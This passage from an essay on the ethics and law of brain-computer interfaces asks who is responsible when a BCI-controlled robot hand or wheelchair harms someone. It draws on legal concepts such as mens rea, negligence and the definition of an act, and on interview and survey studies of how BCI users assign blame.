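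They therefore advise BCI users to reconsider their first assessment of their own responsibility. Frank can do little with this sensible advice on his own, because he has only his memory of the attempt and the sight of the spill. Both are as consistent with a lapse of concentration as with a fault in the machine.

Whether he is responsible depends on moral and legal rules as well as on the facts. The rules for punishing someone differ from the rules for making them pay compensation.

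### Mens rea and negligence

Vlek and colleagues begin with a maxim of American criminal law that a person is guilty of a prohibited act only if he also had a guilty mind, or mens rea. This normally requires him to be aware of what he is doing while he does it. A user who is unsure whether he is moving the robot hand may lack this awareness. They compare him to a sleepwalker, whose acts count as involuntary and who may therefore escape at least part of the responsibility.

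The comparison is loose. Frank is awake, means to pass the coffee, and knows he is trying to, but he doesn't know whether his attempt is working. He also never wanted to burn Louis, so he would not be guilty of intentional assault even if the BCI had worked perfectly.

Negligence is the greater danger for Frank because it does not require awareness. A person is negligent if he unintentionally causes harm by failing to take the care that a reasonably prudent person would take in similar circumstances. If Frank says he was distracted, he admits to a legally relevant error that he did not make.

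Such an admission could be important evidence, because much of the care that a BCI user takes is mental and nobody else can observe it. When a car hits someone, witnesses can say whether the driver was watching the road. The admission would probably do the most damage if Louis sued for compensation, where ordinary carelessness can be enough. For a crime, the US Model Penal Code, the basis for many states' statutes, requires a gross departure from reasonable care, and a moment's inattention would rarely amount to that.

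Frank's admission might be irrelevant even if it is true. If his mind did wander, but the robot hand dropped the cup because of a faulty motor, his distraction made no difference to what happened to Louis.

Fred, whose wheelchair hit Ken, is in a similar position. He wanted to go left and did not want to hurt anyone, so his liability also depends on whether he was negligent. If his brain activity produced the turn, a court would ask whether a careful user would have turned with Ken standing there. If the chair's software produced it, the court would have to consider Fred's earlier decisions, such as driving close to people in a chair that he knew could take over. Even then, Fred may sincerely testify that he made the turn, because it matched his intention, and so accept blame for what the software did. He could also make the opposite mistake and blame the manufacturer for a turn that he commanded.

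Fiachra O'Brolchain and Bert Gordijn, writing in Grübler and Hildt's *Brain-Computer Interfaces in Their Ethical, Social and Cultural Contexts* (2014), which also contains the chapter on Frank, propose as a remedy a recorder similar to an aircraft's black box. It would log every step from the user's brain signals to the device's movement. They fear that without one, people could do harm on purpose and blame a malfunction.

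In Fred's case, the record would show whether the turn followed a decoded command or came from the chair's software. Experts might still be unable to tell whether he had performed the mental task properly, because they would have to interpret the same noisy signals that the decoder may have misread. O'Brolchain and Gordijn also worry that governments or companies could get hold of such recordings.

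### When a mistaken judgment helps

Vlek and colleagues think an inflated judgment of agency could also have benefits. Beginners often have no idea whether they are doing the right thing, and believing they are in control might help them through this stage. This belief might also make the BCI feel like their own. Psychologists have found that people like an object better when they own it (the mere ownership effect), and a user who likes a BCI may tolerate its errors more easily. Positive feelings also help restore mental energy, so training might be less tiring.

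The pilot studies did not test any of this, because no participant was learning to control a working BCI. Interviews with BCI users give some support to the part about forgiving errors. One user, whom the researchers call Robert, said he did better not to care when the system selected left instead of right, because wondering why made the next attempt go wrong too.

But a beginner who feels fully in control has more reason to take each error personally, which Robert was trying to avoid. Her belief that she is in control keeps her practicing, but it could also make her blame herself, as Frank does, once she moves on to hot coffee. A trainer who encouraged this belief would be misleading her until he corrected it, and he would have to do so before she made that move.

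### Feeling like an agent and being one

One objection is that none of this tells us much about who really acted. Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference*, cite Haselager's article as research on the sense of agency, and point out that this sense does not necessarily match actual agency, by which they mean the capacity to act in the world. Their example is a patient with Parkinson's disease whose brain implant improves her movement. She can do more than before, but her sense of agency may decline because she feels alienated from the device.

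Haselager would agree that feeling responsible and being responsible can differ, since his argument depends on it. Frank's feeling cannot make him responsible for the spill, but it can determine what he tells Louis, an insurer or a court, and whether he lies awake over it. He might even pay for the damage because he mistakenly believes he caused it.

Tesink and colleagues also consider whether a user and a device could become integrated closely enough to form a single agent. They focus mainly on devices that read and stimulate the brain to treat psychiatric disorders, and they leave questions of responsibility for later work. If the robot hand did count as part of Frank, it would make little sense to ask whether he or the machine spilled the coffee. He would have caused the spill, as he would with a slip of his own hand, but he would not necessarily be to blame.

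### Choosing an unreliable device

A more serious objection is that Frank may be responsible because he chose to use a BCI, whatever he felt when the cup tipped over.

O'Brolchain and Gordijn start from Aristotle's view that people are responsible for an action only if it originates in them and they know what they are doing. If a mechanical fault causes a crash despite a driver's best efforts, he is not responsible for it. A traveler is also not responsible for an infestation if an insect got into her luggage without her knowledge. Frank seems to be in the same position, because he neither controlled the fault nor knew about it.

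They report, however, that Gerd Grübler rejected this conclusion in 2011, arguing that someone who chooses to use a BCI is responsible for its whole performance, even without causal control over each movement. *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces*, a review of the literature, describes similar views that compare the BCI user to the driver of a car, the parent of a child or the owner of a dog. A dog owner may have to pay for a bite even though it was the dog's action. On this view, Frank could owe Louis money even if he was right to say "I didn't do that."

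O'Brolchain and Gordijn object that the computer may still misread the user's brain, with results ranging from clicking on the wrong link to bombing the wrong place. But this does not refute Grübler, because people, such as dog owners, can be responsible for risks they cannot remove.

A more promising question is how free and well informed Frank's choice was. A person who cannot move without a BCI does not choose it as freely as people choose to keep a dog. Frank also needs to know how large the risk is. Suppose that passing the coffee takes ten commands, and that the BCI gets each one right 90% of the time, the rate that the pilots imitated. If the errors are independent, at least one command will go wrong in about 65% of attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). If Frank knew this, his use of hot coffee is hard to excuse. If the manufacturer had assured him that the robot hand was safe, much of the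 responsibility would pass to the manufacturer.

Later legal work also allows for this kind of responsibility. According to *Understanding the Ethical Issues of Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs)*, Bublitz and colleagues argued in 2018 that users can be liable in three situations:

- They perform a harmful action while using a BCI.
- They fail to prevent harmful effects that result from its use.
- The use of the BCI has harmful results that were foreseeable.

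In the first situation, Frank has a good defense if the robot hand malfunctioned. In the second, much depends on whether he saw the cup tipping and could have stopped it. A user who only selects a goal may be able to start a movement but not guide it, so he would need a stop command that works even when the rest of the BCI doesn't. The third situation depends on what he knew about the error rate.

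None of these situations requires Frank to feel that he was moving the robot hand. Haselager's problem therefore matters less for compensation, since a court could make Frank pay without settling whether his brain activity caused the spill. It still matters for blame and guilt, and for any case that depends on Frank's account of what he was doing.

The same review mentions Schönau's proposal to set the range of liability according to how much control each type of BCI gives its user. This would be difficult to apply to Fred's chair, because under shared control the user's share changes from moment to moment.

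### An act without a bodily movement

A criminal court would also have to decide whether Frank acted at all before considering his state of mind. A crime normally requires an act, which the Model Penal Code defines as "a bodily movement". German legal scholars use a similar definition, a bodily movement controlled by the will. The code does not count movements during sleep as voluntary acts, so a court may never consider a sleepwalker's mens rea.

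Suppose Frank hated Louis and deliberately used the BCI to pour coffee over him. He would have a guilty mind, but his body would have remained still. Courts may not punish people for something no law prohibits, so if they took the definition literally, they would have to acquit him. Military drone pilots do not raise this problem, because they move a joystick, however far away the drone is.

A court could perhaps treat a prosthetic arm as part of the body, since it functions as an arm and its user may experience it as one. Calling a robot hand on the other side of the table part of the body would stretch the term too far. In *When Thinking is Doing*, Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu argue that the law should generally treat actions through a BCI like any others, and should broaden its definition of action as "willed bodily movement" to include them.

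The simplest way to broaden the legal definition of an act would be to include any mental act that affects the outside world, but this could threaten freedom of thought. The law has traditionally not regulated thoughts, and a Roman legal maxim holds that nobody shall be punished for them. Under the new definition, a man's sexual fantasies about a colleague could become a legally relevant act if she somehow knew of them and he could foresee that they would distress her. Lawmakers could avoid this by including only mental acts that operate a device.

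Even then, the law would not cover everything a BCI does. The people whose brain responses steered a cursor without their knowledge performed no mental act to move it, so they would still not have acted in the legal sense, even if the cursor had controlled something dangerous.

Changing the definition would also bring back Haselager's question. To convict someone like Fred, a prosecutor would have to show that a particular mental act produced a particular turn of the wheelchair. Fred is the only witness to his mental acts, and he can't tell whether the chair turned because of them.

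### Whom users blame

Frank is an invented character, and his self-blame is a prediction about how real users would react. For *What is it like to use a BCI?* (2020), Kögel, Jox and Friedrich interviewed nine people with physical impairments who had taken part in BCI studies. The eight who had managed to operate a BCI all felt that they were the agents when it worked, but they disagreed about failures.

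Two of the men sound very much like Frank. Walter, as the researchers call him, got cross with himself when the system carried out a wrong command, and thought, "Oh, apparently I didn't concentrate properly." Wolfgang said he felt responsible because the computer could not help what it did. Both had had only three sessions with a BCI that detects which of several flashing symbols a person is paying attention to.

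Neil and Nicole, who had steered robotic arms using electrodes in their brains, were more inclined to blame the technology. Neil admitted that the system worked less well when he was tired, but he also mentioned poor programming and overheating robots. Nicole said that more often than not the technical team had to find out what was wrong with the training, the hardware or the software, because "my brain was doing what it was supposed to do."

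Kögel and colleagues suggest that users may claim their successes and reject responsibility for their failures. They cite users saying "I did execute" for a success and "there was a wrong command" for a failure. This is weak evidence, since Walter used the second phrase in the same sentence in which he said he was cross with himself. Nicole may also have been right, as she had a team of engineers looking for faults. She had used her BCI in more than 100 sessions and Neil in more than 50, so they had seen much more of what can go wrong than Walter and Wolfgang had. But there were too few people, and their devices were too different, to tell whether experience made the difference.

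The interviews do not show how users would react to hurting somebody. The failures people described were mostly wrong selections and poor training sessions, which are easier to be relaxed about than a burn.

The public takes a firmer view. *Thoughts Unlocked by Technology* (Schmid, Friedrich and colleagues, 2021) reports an online survey of 1,000 people in Germany, aged 18 to 65, conducted in summer 2018. After watching a two-minute video in which a paralyzed person controlled a robotic arm and a woman flew a small drone, 76.1% agreed that the user is responsible for actions carried out through a BCI, 5.8% disagreed, and the rest were neutral. *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* reports that most BCI researchers in an earlier survey, which Haselager co-authored, also held users responsible.

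Only 7.6% of the German respondents said that they had ever tried a BCI, and the statement they rated did not mention accidents, faulty decoders or software that takes over. Many of them may have been thinking of a device that does what its user wants. We can therefore infer little from their answers about how they would judge Frank, and even less about how they would judge Fred.

Schmid and colleagues contrast this result with a tendency among BCI users to deny responsibility, at least for unsuccessful or harmful actions. They base this on another set of interviews, with 24 people who had used BCIs for non-medical purposes, including gamers, developers and pilots in a flight simulator. A gamer whose character walks into a wall has less reason to feel guilty than a man who has burned his neighbor, so these interviews may not show how Frank would react either.

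The interviews with Walter and Wolfgang make Frank's reaction believable, but those with Neil and Nicole suggest that many users would react differently. Haselager's original prediction that users would be uncertain fits the interviews better than Frank's story does. Wolfgang even changed his mind as he talked. He first said he had probably not concentrated hard enough, then added that the measurement might have been poor or the computer might have had too little time. Vlek and colleagues recommend this kind of second look, and it left him unsure.

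False confessions and false denials would both be a problem in court. If judges and jurors think as the German respondents did, they will more readily believe a user who blames himself than one who blames the machine, even when the machine was at fault.
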